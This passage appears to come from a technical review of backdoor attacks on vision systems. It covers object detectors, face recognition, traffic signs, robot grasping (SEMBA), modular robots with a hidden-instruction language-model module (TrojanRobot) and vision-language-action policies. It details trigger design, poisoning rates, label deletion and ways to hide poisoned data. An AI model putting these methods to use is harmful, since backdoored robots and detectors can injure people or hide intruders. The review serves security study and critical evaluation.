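On COCO, BadDet+ hid 97.0% of triggered objects from FCOS, 98.5% from Faster R-CNN and 97.6% from DINO. Clean mAP fell by about one point on the first two but by six on DINO, from 50.4% to 44.4%, so the assumptions in the mathematical argument seem to fit DINO less well. Some older attacks lowered DINO's mAP even more. A customer who knows DINO's normal COCO score might notice a six-point loss, but one who trains it on private data has no such score for comparison.

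### Whether poisoned data are enough

BadDet+ requires an attacker who controls training, and Dunnett and colleagues argue that this stronger attacker is necessary. They conclude that poisoned data alone is not enough for disappearance attacks, and is enough for misclassification attacks only on some detectors.

The main evidence comes from runs on traffic signs at increasing poisoning rates. In the attack by Luo and colleagues, more poisoning made more signs disappear from the detector's output but also lowered clean mAP, and the attack did not match BadDet+ on FCOS at any poisoning rate tested. In the misclassification runs, Faster R-CNN and FCOS kept labeling some signs with their real class even when the attacker had poisoned every eligible image.

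On individual detectors, other attacks sometimes matched or beat BadDet+. On DINO, the attack by Luo and colleagues made 97.9% of COCO objects disappear, about as many as BadDet+. On traffic signs, simply deleting boxes gave an ASR of 94.4% on DINO and a clean mAP of 56.3%, higher than BadDet+'s 53.2%. On YOLOv5, the original BadDet misclassification attack beat BadDet+, with an ASR of 96.6% against 92.0% and a TDR of 3.1% against 7.5%.

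It is therefore fair to call data poisoning "unreliable", but "not enough" is too strong. The unreliability matters most to an attacker who doesn't know which detector the victim will train, as data-only attackers usually don't. The conclusion also doesn't cover object generation, an attack that Dunnett and colleagues did not redesign because the existing methods already work well.

They attribute the differences to how detectors learn. During training, a detector matches its predicted boxes to the annotated objects. DINO and YOLOv5 match one prediction to each object, so the whole correction from a false label falls on that prediction. Faster R-CNN and FCOS can match several, which spreads the correction and leaves some boxes with the real class. In a disappearance attack, the predictions on the deleted object are counted among a very large number of background predictions, so they make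 up only a tiny part of the loss.

This fits the traffic sign results better than the COCO results. On COCO, DINO with the BadDet backdoor still reported the real class for 58.3% of the objects, a higher share than Faster R-CNN did.

### Real objects in front of a classifier

In most of these tests, a program draws the trigger into the image. The most detailed early test of classifiers with real objects is *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, by Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven ordinary objects on or near the face, and trained three face-recognition networks. The attacker controlled only the data and poisoned a quarter of the training images.

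| Trigger | ASR, VGG16 | ASR, DenseNet | ASR, ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

The two remaining triggers, both temporary tattoos, scored between 95% and 99%. Networks without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99% to 100%, so the dot stickers lowered it by about ten points in two of the three networks. Wenger and colleagues nevertheless call the effect on clean accuracy negligible.

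Earrings failed as triggers because they hang at the edge of the face, and face-recognition networks rely mainly on the middle. When Wenger and colleagues edited the earrings onto the face, the attack success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, it fell from 99% to 81%. An attacker who uses a physical trigger therefore has to place it in an area the network already relies on.

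The attacker does not need photographs of people wearing the object. Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, and the real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the digital ones. Chen and colleagues had found that they needed real photographs among the poisoned images. The studies may disagree because they used very different amounts of poison. Wenger and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of the training data.

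In a harder test, the attacker could supply pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset. Four of the six triggers that worked before still scored at least 97%, while the dot stickers fell to 85% and the white tape to 68%. All these tests used new photographs of the volunteers who also appeared in the training data, wearing the same objects, so they don't show how well the backdoor works on people who weren't in that data.

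A trigger can also be an object's orientation. *Just Rotate it* (2022) poisoned traffic-sign classifiers with digitally rotated images, then tested them on 30 photographs of a real stop sign at each angle. Digital rotation also turns the background, which stays upright when someone turns a real sign. The backdoor still worked about as well as in the digital test, except at 15 degrees, where the attack success rate dropped by roughly 15% to 40%.

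Invisible triggers are much less effective in front of a camera. According to Wang and colleagues' paper on visible triggers, these pixel changes are so small that blurring the image or printing and photographing it can destroy them. The researchers instead use an object that suits the scene, such as a red flower next to a dog. A language model chooses the object, an image generator paints it into the training pictures in many different forms, and another model checks the result. This saves the attacker from taking hundreds of photographs. At test time, the attacker can hold up a real red flower.

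### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

*Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) used blue T-shirts with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50 each, to hide people from object detectors. The team filmed three volunteers, cut the films into about 500 images and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. The boxed people included some wearing the same bear on black or yellow shirts, so the detector had to learn the combination of colour and bear. The poisoned images made up about 3% of the training set.

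The test used 19 videos of people who were not in the poisoned images. The table covers the scenes in which people moved around and gives the share of frames in which the wearer escaped detection. CenterNet, like the two YOLO models, predicts all boxes in one pass.

| Scene | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, 3 videos | 1–2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor, 1 video | up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
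| Open outdoor area, 5 videos | up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car-park entrance, 3 videos | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowded sports ground, 3 videos | up to 10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

Clean mAP stayed the same or rose slightly. The detector still found people who wore the bear in other colours, including colours absent from the training images.

These scores evidently leave out the frames without the bear, so they don't measure how well the attack hides someone for a whole walk past a camera. The detector found the wearer when they turned around and the bear was out of view. In one of the indoor videos the wearer turns a full circle, yet CenterNet's score is 100%. A guard watching the detector's output would have seen the person appear halfway through the turn. Ma and colleagues also left out another car-park video, in which everyone walks away from the camera, because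 it shows no trigger.

The roughly 11,800 frames amount to only about 200 seconds of video at 60 frames per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 19 scenes are a better measure of the test's size. Ma and colleagues also added 50 training images with poor light or long distances to make the attack work in difficult scenes, so an attacker has to prepare for the conditions at the site.

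An attacker could instead wear a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern, which needs no access to training. Ma and colleagues cite success rates of 64% indoors and 47% outdoors for one such shirt. They warn that the figures come from different test videos, and the shirt was also tested on an older detector, YOLOv2. The backdoor's advantage is probably real but hard to measure from these numbers.

With poisoned data alone, the wearer usually escaped detection by Faster R-CNN in fewer than 5% of frames, although the rate exceeded 80% in a few videos. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reports an average escape rate of up to 94% when the attacker uses the same images but also changes the loss, and an average of 78% when a victim adds new classes to a backdoored CenterNet.

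The failure on Faster R-CNN agrees with Dunnett and colleagues' finding, but the success on the other three detectors does not fit their conclusion that an attacker must control training to make objects disappear. Trigger size may explain the difference, since their blue square covers at most 1% of the object's box, while a T-shirt covers much of the person. The T-shirt attack also has to hide only one class.

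An attacker can use an earlier attack, TransCAB, to hide the T-shirt from anyone who inspects the training data. TransCAB exploits the way software shrinks images before training. The full-size image looks harmless and has correct annotations, and the trigger appears only in the smaller copy used for training. Ma and colleagues note that randomly resizing the image twice defeats this attack.

### Real traffic signs

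*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks on sign and vehicle detectors with videos from moving cars and drones. It concludes that digitally poisoned data produce effective real-world attacks on classifiers but not on detectors. The paper's own method, Morph, divides a training picture into a grid and adds objects carrying photographed triggers to the empty cells. In the paper's videos, the trigger makes a detector classify a real Give Way sign as a 110 km/h sign and miss real stop signs.

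Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on Mapillary photographs with a blue square edited in, then tested them on the real signs from this project. The next table shows how BadDet+ performed on edited and real triggers in matching positions.

| Detector | Disappearance ASR, edited | Real | Misclassification ASR, edited | Real | TDR, edited | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 96.4% | 85.2% | 6.8% | 44.4% |
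| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 4.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 95.7% | 81.5% | 2.0% | 18.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 92.0% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 30.9% |

Disappearance lost 13 to 34 points. Misclassification seems to survive better, losing 8 to 24 points, but as measured by TDR, real signs kept their true class far more often than edited ones. FCOS still reported the true class for 44% of the real signs. The photographs of real signs also differ from the Mapillary images in other ways, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap.

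Attacks that only poison data gave very uneven results on the same real signs.

| Detector | BadDet ASR | BadDet TDR | Morph ASR | Morph TDR | Disappearance, deleted boxes | Disappearance, Morph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% | 99.0% | 75.7% | 84.0% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| DINO | 79.8% | 22.2% | 42.1% | 34.3% | 70.3% | 54.9% |
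| YOLOv5 | 82.1% | 21.8% | 73.7% | 30.1% | 35.5% | 50.7% |

Faster R-CNN shows most clearly why the ASR needs a second measure. BadDet made it report the false class for 94% of the real signs, but it also reported the true class for 99%. The 0.5% in the disappearance column means that this detector hardly ever misses a real sign by itself, so nearly all of the 62% that vanished under BadDet+ did so because of the backdoor.

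Doan and colleagues' conclusion about digital poisoning holds for disappearance on three of the four detectors. It is too strong for misclassification, because BadDet made both DINO and YOLOv5 misclassify most real signs. Morph had a higher misclassification ASR on real signs than on edited ones with every detector, as expected of a method that trains on photographed triggers, but it seldom beat the simpler attacks. Dunnett and colleagues had to adapt Morph's disappearance version to work on any class, so that part of the comparison may be unfair to Morph.

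The gap may be much smaller in thermal images. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) uses temperature as part of the trigger for object detectors that use infrared cameras. It reports an ASR of up to 98.21% on standard datasets and up to 98.38% with a real camera at a traffic intersection and in a parking lot. Both numbers are best results, so the typical difference could be larger. *Phantom* uses an interaction between objects as the trigger instead of a fixed object. Its backdoor interferes with non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector removes overlapping boxes for the same object, and can make objects appear, disappear, change class or shift position. The paper reports that the attack also works in physical environments.

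## Experiments on models that choose where to grasp

A grasping arm usually clears a table one object at a time, starting with the place that scores highest on its quality map. Li and colleagues' attack, SEMBA (Shortcut-enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack), gives the trigger the highest score, so the arm goes there first. On their project page, they describe their study as the first of backdoors in robot grasping.

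They name two harms, both in handovers between a person and a robot. If the trigger is on the hand of someone passing an object to the arm, the arm clamps the hand. If the trigger is on an object the arm is passing to a person, it determines which part the arm holds, so a trigger on a knife's handle makes the arm grip the handle and hold out the blade.

*Safe AI-Powered Visual Grasping for Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the study's first author, adds a case in which the trigger object only lies next to a hand. The gripper opens to take the object and hits the hand. This attack is easier because the attacker can leave the trigger where people reach instead of getting it onto another person, although somebody's hand must be there when the gripper arrives.

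### A trigger that is easier to learn than any object

Grasping data contain no classes, so the trigger has to score higher than anything else on the table. Li and colleagues therefore use the dataset's statistics to choose the trigger's appearance.

Before training, software usually normalises each image channel (red, green, blue and depth) by subtracting the dataset's mean for that channel and dividing by the standard deviation. In pictures of objects on a pale table, the red channel might have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A red value of 0 then becomes −4.7, while a value of 1 becomes only 2.0. If green and blue behave the same way, a black square is a far more extreme input than a white one, which makes it easy for the network to learn.

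SEMBA searches for the most extreme value. Each of the four channels can be 0 or 1, which gives 16 candidates, such as "black, at maximum depth". Let $V_d$ be a candidate and $D_i(j,k)$ the value of image $i$ at pixel $(j,k)$. In slightly simplified notation, the search picks the candidate and pixel with the largest ratio

$$\frac{\operatorname{E}\big|V_d-D_i(j,k)\big|}{\operatorname{Var}\big|V_d-D_i(j,k)\big|},$$

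where the mean and the variance run over all images. The ratio is high when the candidate differs greatly from what the images show at that pixel and does so in nearly every image. The winner differs from dataset to dataset.

| Dataset | Scenes | Images | Trigger colour | Trigger depth | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | One real object | 885 | Black | Maximum | 25% | about 199 |
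| Jacquard | One simulated object | about 50,000 | Black | Minimum | 5% | about 2,250 |
| CBRGD | Several real objects | over 800 | White | Maximum | 25% | about 180 |
| OCID | Several real objects | over 1,700 | Blue | Minimum | 5% | about 80 |

The attacker paints a square trigger of this value into both the colour image and the depth image. In the training images, the attacker may give a few of the trigger's 16 small squares the opposite value, the one with the lowest ratio, so that the network learns to tolerate interference. To position the trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate grasping model and centres the trigger on the pixel that the model scores highest as a place to grip. The attacker then deletes all the correct grasp labels and labels only the trigger.

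One reason to poison both the colour and depth images is that an attacker who controls only the data doesn't know whether the victim will train a model on colour, depth or both.

The tests of these design choices use Cornell, whose test set has only about 89 images, so each image accounts for 1.1 percentage points of the attack success rate (ASR). With the trigger at a fixed position, black had an ASR of 96.6% and white, the colour with the lowest ratio, had 58.4%. This difference of 34 images is good evidence that the colour matters. But the other six colours scored between 78.7% and 92.1%, so an attacker who picked a colour at random would usually have done fairly well.

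The evidence for the refinements is much weaker. Mixing in the opposite value raised the score for black from 96.6% to 97.8%, a difference of one image. Compared with random positions, using the surrogate model's positions raised the score by four images when the model used colour and depth, and by one image when it used only colour or only depth. These gains could easily be chance, though Li and colleagues present them as proof that the refinements work.

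Even when every poisoned image had the trigger in the same place, the attack success rate was 79.8% on test images with the trigger in random places. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, and random zooming and rotation during training also moved the trigger.

### Results on four datasets

Li and colleagues attacked five convolutional models, including GG-CNN, the design by Morrison and colleagues that produces the three maps. They report three scores. Original accuracy is measured on clean data with a model trained on clean data, and clean accuracy is measured on clean images with the backdoored model. To measure attack accuracy, the ASR for this task, they add a trigger at a random place in every test image and count how often the predicted grip matches the label on the trigger.

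| Dataset | Model and input | Original | Clean | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | GR-ConvNet, colour and depth | 97.7% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| Cornell | FCG-Net, depth | 91.0% | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| Cornell | SE-ResUNet, depth | 98.8% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Cornell | GG-CNN2, depth | 65.0% | 64.0% | 59.6% |
| Jacquard | GR-ConvNet, colour and depth | 94.6% | 89.0% | 87.2% |
| Jacquard | GG-CNN, colour and depth | 85.4% | 85.1% | 77.9% |
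| CBRGD | GR-ConvNet, colour and depth | 84.1% | 81.7% | 98.8% |
| OCID | GR-ConvNet, colour and depth | 61.6% | 57.6% | 97.2% |
| OCID | FCG-Net, colour and depth | 55.4% | 54.2% | 99.4% |
| OCID | GG-CNN, colour and depth | 29.4% | 23.2% | 89.8% |

The attack worked on nearly every model. The clear exception, GG-CNN2 with depth alone, was also poor at grasping without the backdoor. The scoring rule may understate the danger, because it doesn't count a grip on the trigger if the angle is more than 30° off, even though a gripper at that angle can still close on a person's hand.

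Li and colleagues write that the attack had little effect on ordinary performance. The 6.7-point drop for GR-ConvNet on Cornell is hard to interpret, because they took the original accuracy of 97.7% from the paper that introduced the model instead of training an honest version. Where they trained both versions on Cornell, accuracy fell by 0 to 7.8 points. On OCID, GG-CNN lost about a fifth of its correct grips. A user with an honest model for comparison might notice losses of this size.

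On the two datasets with several objects per scene, attack accuracy was usually well above clean accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes more effective as scenes become more complex. But the two scores measure tasks of different difficulty. Clean accuracy on OCID is low because the model has to find a good grip in a pile of varied objects. The trigger is always the same plain square, so clutter may not affect the attack.

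The number of poisoned images doesn't explain the differences between datasets either. Jacquard had nearly thirty times as many as OCID, yet GR-ConvNet's attack accuracy was ten points lower on Jacquard. Any of three other differences could be the reason: Jacquard is simulated, uses a different trigger, and was the only dataset for which training did not include random zooming and rotation.

The deleted labels should make the poisoned images easy to find. OCID has about 75,000 grasp labels, roughly 44 per image, and Cornell has about six per image. An image of a full table with labels only on a blue square would stand out in a count of labels per image, and to anyone who opened it. Li and colleagues list the visible colour trigger as a limitation.

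### Average scores over the course of training

To find out how much poison the attack needs, Li and colleagues trained GR-ConvNet on OCID, with colour and depth, at seven poisoning rates.

| Poisoning rate | Average attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5% |
| 0.04% (one image) | 46.8% |
| 0.2% | 63.5% |
| 1% | 78.4% |
| 5% | 84.9% |
| 25% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 96.4% |

Li and colleagues calculated these averages in an unusual way. Training runs for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and they measured attack accuracy after each one. They then divided the epochs into groups of five and averaged the best score from each group. A group that scored 20%, 30%, 90%, 25% and 35% would count as 90%, although its mean is 40%. This method overstates the attack's accuracy, most of all where scores vary widely from one epoch to the next, which makes the 46.8% for a single poisoned image especially doubtful.

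The averages also include the early epochs, when the network has learned little. At a 5% poisoning rate, the model's attack accuracy is 84.9% on average but 97.2% in the main results. A victim deploys one finished model, so the averages are useful for comparing poisoning rates but don't predict how often that model would grip the trigger.

At a poisoning rate of zero, where there is no backdoor, the average is still 26.5%. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the attack can work without poisoned data, because the network has natural shortcuts that resemble their trigger. A simpler reading is that a bold square looks like something to grip. Their plots for three models show that attack accuracy without poisoning starts high and falls sharply as the network learns its ordinary task. A fully trained model without a backdoor therefore seldom chooses the square, so most of the attack's success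 against fully trained models must come from the backdoor. The 26.5% is a baseline for judging the other rows and should not be counted as a successful attack.

The same kind of average measures the effect of poisoning only one image in each colour-and-depth pair. All three runs used a poisoning rate of 5%, and each test used the same kind of trigger as the training.

| Trigger in | Clean accuracy | Average attack accuracy |
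|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth | 57.6% | 84.9% |
| Colour only | 56.5% | 73.6% |
| Depth only | 59.3% | 2.5% |

The colour part of the trigger accounted for most of the attack's success. The failure of the depth trigger is surprising, since models that used depth alone had some of the highest attack accuracies on Cornell. The OCID trigger imitates the holes that a depth camera leaves in its image where it gets no reading, for example on a shiny surface. If clean images contain many such holes with no grasp label on them, the network may learn to ignore them, at least when it also has a colour image to use. This could explain the failure, but nobody has tested it, and the result comes from a single model on a single dataset.

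### Trials with a real arm

For the physical tests, Li and colleagues used a small industrial arm, the UFactory xArm 5, and a depth camera fixed above the table. They stuck a printed square or the dial of a reflective smartwatch onto a wooden cube and moved it into view. All trials used GR-ConvNet with colour and depth images, and each score below comes from 200 attempts.

| Scene and trigger | No trigger: correct grip predicted | No trigger: object gripped | Trigger: grip predicted on it | Trigger gripped |
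|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, printed black square | 95.5% | 92.5% | 70.5% | 68.5% |
| Clutter, printed blue square | 78.0% | 69.5% | 93.5% | 81.5% |
| Clutter, watch with blue screen | 78.5% | not reported | 95.5% | not reported |
| Clutter, watch with black screen | 79.0% | not reported | 81.5% | not reported |

The single-object trials used a model trained on the Cornell dataset at a poisoning rate of 25%, and the printed square reproduced only the colour component of the trigger. The arm gripped the trigger in 17 of 20 attempts when it was next to the glue, but in only 5 of 20 when it was next to a strawberry.

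The cluttered scenes were piles of soft toys, and the model was trained on OCID with a poisoning rate of 5%. The watch supplied the depth part of the trigger because its reflective dial leaves a hole in the depth image. With a blue screen it reproduced both the colour and the hole, and with a black screen only the hole. The full trigger beat the printed blue square by just 4 attempts in 200, so the printed square would serve an attacker almost as well, although Li and colleagues consider the full trigger superior. The watch was also awkward to use, since it produced a usable hole only near the centre of the camera's view and at some distance from other objects.

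The black screen worked far better than the 2.5% from the depth-only test would suggest. The two results are consistent because this model had learned the trigger in both the colour and depth images and may respond to it in just one. A black screen also appears as a dark square in the colour image, so the effect may not come from depth alone.

Li and colleagues tested the backdoored model with and without the trigger, but they report no trials of an honest model with the same cube. That control is important because a wooden cube is easy to grip, so an honest model might choose it too. With one other object on the table, an honest model choosing at random would go for the cube half the time, and 70.5% is not very far above that. The clutter result is much stronger evidence. Among 20 toys, a random choice would land on the cube about once in 21 attempts, compared with 187 of 200 in the trial.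 A hard cube with flat sides may be easier to grip than a soft toy, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack works better in clutter, as it did on the datasets. But the two sets of trials also differed in training data, poisoning rate, trigger colour and objects. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that OCID's varied lighting and backgrounds helped the trigger carry over to the real scene.

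In the counted trials, the experimenters pulled their hands away before the arm moved, so the arm gripped the cube and never a person. Their demonstration videos show the two handover cases. The trials therefore show that a printed square can redirect a real arm, but they don't measure how often the arm would catch a moving hand or one that its owner pulls back.

The trigger also has to lie fairly flat. It worked when Li and colleagues moved or turned it on the table, but the success rate fell considerably when they tilted it far from the camera. This matters more for a hand than for a cube, because people rarely hold out a hand with its back parallel to the table. Li and colleagues plan to design three-dimensional triggers to solve this.

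### How the attack compares with object generation

Li and colleagues say that backdoors in detectors generally aim to evade detection, as when a criminal wears clothing that hides them, whereas theirs changes the order of grasping. They also say that existing triggers are mostly tied to a class. Neither description covers the object generation attack that Chan and colleagues published three years earlier in *BadDet*, which the grasping study does not cite. In that attack, as in the grasping attack, the model learns to produce an output at the trigger, whatever else is in the picture. The comparison that follows is an inference from the two methods, not a finding of either paper.

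Object generation and SEMBA use nearly the same poisoned annotations. In object generation, the attacker draws a box around the trigger and labels it a person, while in SEMBA the attacker draws a grasp rectangle on the trigger. Chan and colleagues say that disappearance is harder than generation because the attack has to overcome the features of a real object under the trigger. Neither generation nor SEMBA has to do this, which probably helps explain why both have success rates above 90% in many tests.

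A detector reports every object that scores above a fixed threshold, so a trigger that passes it with a confidence of 0.75 produces a false detection of a person, however confident the detector is about the real objects. A grasping arm instead reaches for whatever scores highest. If the trigger scores 0.75 and a cup scores 0.82, the arm takes the cup and the attack fails, at least until the cup is gone. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that outscores every real object in a scene they may never have seen, which is a good reason to look for an extreme colour.

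It may also be why Li and colleagues delete the correct labels. Chan and colleagues leave the true boxes in place because they only need to add a box. The real objects in SEMBA's poisoned images have no labels, so the network learns to score them low whenever the trigger is present. The attack thus combines object generation with something like making every other object disappear. Li and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the labels, so nobody knows how much deleting them contributes. If it contributes little, an attacker could keep the labels and avoid empty annotations that could reveal the attack.

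Li and colleagues are right that their trigger doesn't need a class, whereas an attacker must specify one in a generation attack. But detector attacks can also work without a particular target class. Luo and colleagues, whom the grasping study cites, made objects of any class disappear.

The similarity also suggests that a backdoor in a grasping model would survive fine-tuning by somebody who downloads the model and adapts it to their own objects. The generation backdoor in *BadDet* survived fine-tuning because clean images don't teach the network to ignore the trigger. Clean grasping data, however, may contain squares of a similar colour that carry no grasp label, and these could teach the model to ignore the trigger. Li and colleagues did not try fine-tuning.

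### Later work close to grasping

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a backdoor attack on a grasp detector. The dataset results in Li's thesis are the same as those in the article, so the evidence still comes from one laboratory.

The closest later attack is on pose estimation, which works out an object's position and orientation so that a robot can use them to calculate a grip. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *6DAttack*, report that a trigger makes such a model output a wrong pose chosen by the attacker. Across the models and objects they tested, the ASR reached 100%, and up to 97.7% of the triggered outputs matched the planned wrong pose. Both figures measure pose estimates, and an arm might still hold an object whose estimated pose is slightly off.

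The preprint *6DAttack* (2025) describes an attacker who adds a three-dimensional object to the training images and shifts the pose labels by a fixed offset. The trigger's depth and shape are meant to keep the backdoor working as the viewpoint changes. Li and colleagues found that their flat square was sensitive to such changes. SEMBA sends the arm to the trigger, so the attacker chooses the spot by placing the trigger there. A shifted pose could instead send the arm to a point beside the object, with the trigger elsewhere in view. In *TrapVLA* (2026), which attacks a model that outputs the motion itself, a phrase in the instruction similarly makes the gripper close at a set distance from the intended grip.

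An attacker can make a robot fail at grasping without a backdoor. *AdvGrasp* (2025) changes the shape of objects so that they are harder to lift and less stable in the gripper. This requires no access to the training data, but the attacker has to supply the objects. The attack makes the robot fail to grip the deformed object, whereas SEMBA's attacker can choose something else for the arm to grip.

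## Trials on robots that plan or act from images

The grasping attack by Li and colleagues changes where an arm grips, but ordinary software still plans the movement. Newer robots use learned models for more of the task. Some use a chain of models to turn an instruction into steps and find each object in the camera image, while others use a single policy to turn the image directly into motion. An attacker can try to make these robots handle a different object or let go halfway through a lift. But the harmful behaviour may require many movements, and the robot's controller can block them.

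### Two designs and their weak points

When someone tells a modular robot to put the bread on the plate, a language model splits the instruction into steps (grasp the bread, move to the plate, let go) and sends the names "bread" and "plate" to a vision-language model, which finds both objects in the camera image and returns their positions. Fixed routines then handle the gripping, moving and placing. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the language model or in the vision-language model, for example with the prompt-tuning attack on Grounding DINO, or could add something between the two. Because the fixed routines still produce the motion, the arm moves normally even when it handles the wrong object.

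An end-to-end policy turns the image, often along with the instruction and the arm's joint angles, directly into actions, so it has no separate steps to tamper with. Developers usually take a pretrained policy and fine-tune it on demonstrations from the site where the robot will work. An attacker can poison those demonstrations or supply the pretrained policy. Li, Fu and colleagues warn in *When Attention Betrays* (2026) that attackers can also exploit fine-tuning services, because these accept outside data. *FlipVLA* (2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't interfere with training but flips a limited number of bits in the finished model's stored parameters. This attacker has to read the model's parameters and internal signals, and then get the altered values onto the robot.

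The trigger can now also be outside the image, as a phrase in the instruction or the arm's starting pose.

### TrojanRobot and the swapped objects

Wang and colleagues released TrojanRobot, their attack on modular robots, in 2024 and later retitled the paper *Robot Collapse*. They chose not to poison the main models' training data, partly because trusted providers control it. Robots also use very different vision models, from open-vocabulary detectors to large chat models, and a poisoning method designed for one kind would not work on another. The attack instead uses a module that only rewrites text, which can go in front of any of these models.

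For the bread instruction, a language model extracts the list "bread, plate" from the planner's text. The malicious module receives this list and the camera image. If it detects no trigger object, it returns the list unchanged. If it detects one, it returns "plate, bread", and the language model writes the new order back into the text. The vision model works correctly but is given the wrong object to locate, so the arm tries to put the plate on the bread.

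In the first version, Wang and colleagues built the module by fine-tuning a small vision-language model on 270 examples, half of which showed a yellow CD. Later versions need no training and use a large vision-language model with hidden written instructions that describe the trigger and what to do when it appears. "Backdoor" is a loose term for these later versions, because anyone who reads the instructions will find the trigger described in plain language.

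The physical tests used a UR3e arm, four vision models and 18 everyday tasks, with three runs. The simulated tests used four other robot control programs. All figures in the table are averages over the four systems.

| Version and effect | Trigger object | ASR, simulation | ASR, real arm | Ordinary success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained module, swaps the objects | Yellow CD | 58% | 17% | 53% |
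| Written instructions, swaps the objects | Blue block | 86% | 35% | 50% |
| Written instructions, leaves everything in place | Textured pen | 86% | 56% | 59% |
| Written instructions, handles an object the attacker chose | Yellow CD | 90% | 44% | 59% |

Without any module, the real arm completed 59% of its tasks, from 89% with the best vision model to 31% with the worst. Poor vision also limits the attacker, since a robot that can't find the bread or the plate can't swap them. Wang and colleagues report no significant decline in ordinary performance, but the second version in the table lowered it by nine points.

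The 56% for leaving everything in place is the hardest figure to interpret, because a robot may also do this without an attack if it fails to find an object. The main results don't include a robot without the module tested with the pen in view, so they don't show how many of these failures the module caused.

The trained module often missed its trigger. It gave the planned output for 38% of triggered images taken with the phone used for the training pictures, and for 22% and 32% of those from two robot-mounted cameras. At camera angles between 60 and 75 degrees, the figure was zero. Large models recognise the trigger more reliably but also detect it when it is absent. GPT-4o mistook a blue bin and a blue umbrella for the blue block. Such mistakes set off the attack when no attacker is present and could expose it. Swapping works only if the instruction names at least two objects.

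### Five altered demonstrations on two industrial arms

Zhang and colleagues tested an end-to-end policy on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In one task, the arm sorts grey and black screws into two containers. In the other, called machinery boxing, it collects items from a table and places them on a tray by colour. People recorded demonstrations by operating the arms remotely.

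The attacker adds an ordinary workshop object as the trigger, away from the arm's work area, and alters one segment of the motion. With five demonstrations (10% of the set) poisoned, Zhang and colleagues ran each task ten times with the trigger and ten times without.

| Task | FANUC, ordinary success | FANUC, attack success | xArm 6, ordinary success | xArm 6, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
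| Colour sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Machinery boxing | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The attack worked in 36 of 40 runs. Accidental failures can explain few of these, because the arms failed in only 3 of 40 runs without the trigger. The success rate in each cell of the table is far less certain. After nine successes in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the table can't show that one arm or task is more vulnerable than the other.

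Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the poison did not harm ordinary performance. They report no policy trained on clean demonstrations for comparison, so this conclusion rests on the high scores alone. With 37 successes in 40 runs, any loss was probably small.

It is less clear what the attack made the arms do. In the task descriptions, the attack sends objects to the wrong target or place, but in the picture captions, the arm drops a black screw and a roll of blue solder wire during the lift. To make the arm drop an object, the attack only has to change the gripper command, whereas delivering a screw to the wrong container requires a whole new path. The results are therefore better evidence for drops than for wrong deliveries.

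The pictures show the triggers at the upper right and at the bottom of the overhead camera's view. The trials don't vary the triggers' position or the lighting, though this matters less with a fixed camera than with one on a moving car.

### Why the motion has to be coherent and feasible

A poisoned image for a classifier needs only one false label, whereas a robot demonstration contains hundreds of linked movements, and the altered ones have to add up to something an arm could do. In *BadVLA* (2025), Zhou, Tie and colleagues tested poisoning that ignored this requirement, as a baseline for their own attack on vision-language-action (VLA) models. They paired triggered images with random movements and mixed them into the training data. The resulting model completed none of its tasks, with or without the trigger, so a victim would reject it at the first test.

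They take this as evidence that ordinary data poisoning doesn't work on VLA models. Later attacks have succeeded with poisoned data alone, so the failure more likely came from the random movements than from the attacker's limited access.

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why consistency matters. The model trains on overlapping windows of eight movements, so the same moment appears in several windows. If the attacker changes only an isolated movement, the model learns from some windows to open the gripper and from others, covering nearly the same scene, to keep it shut. The attacker therefore changes at least eight movements in a row, starting when the trigger appears.

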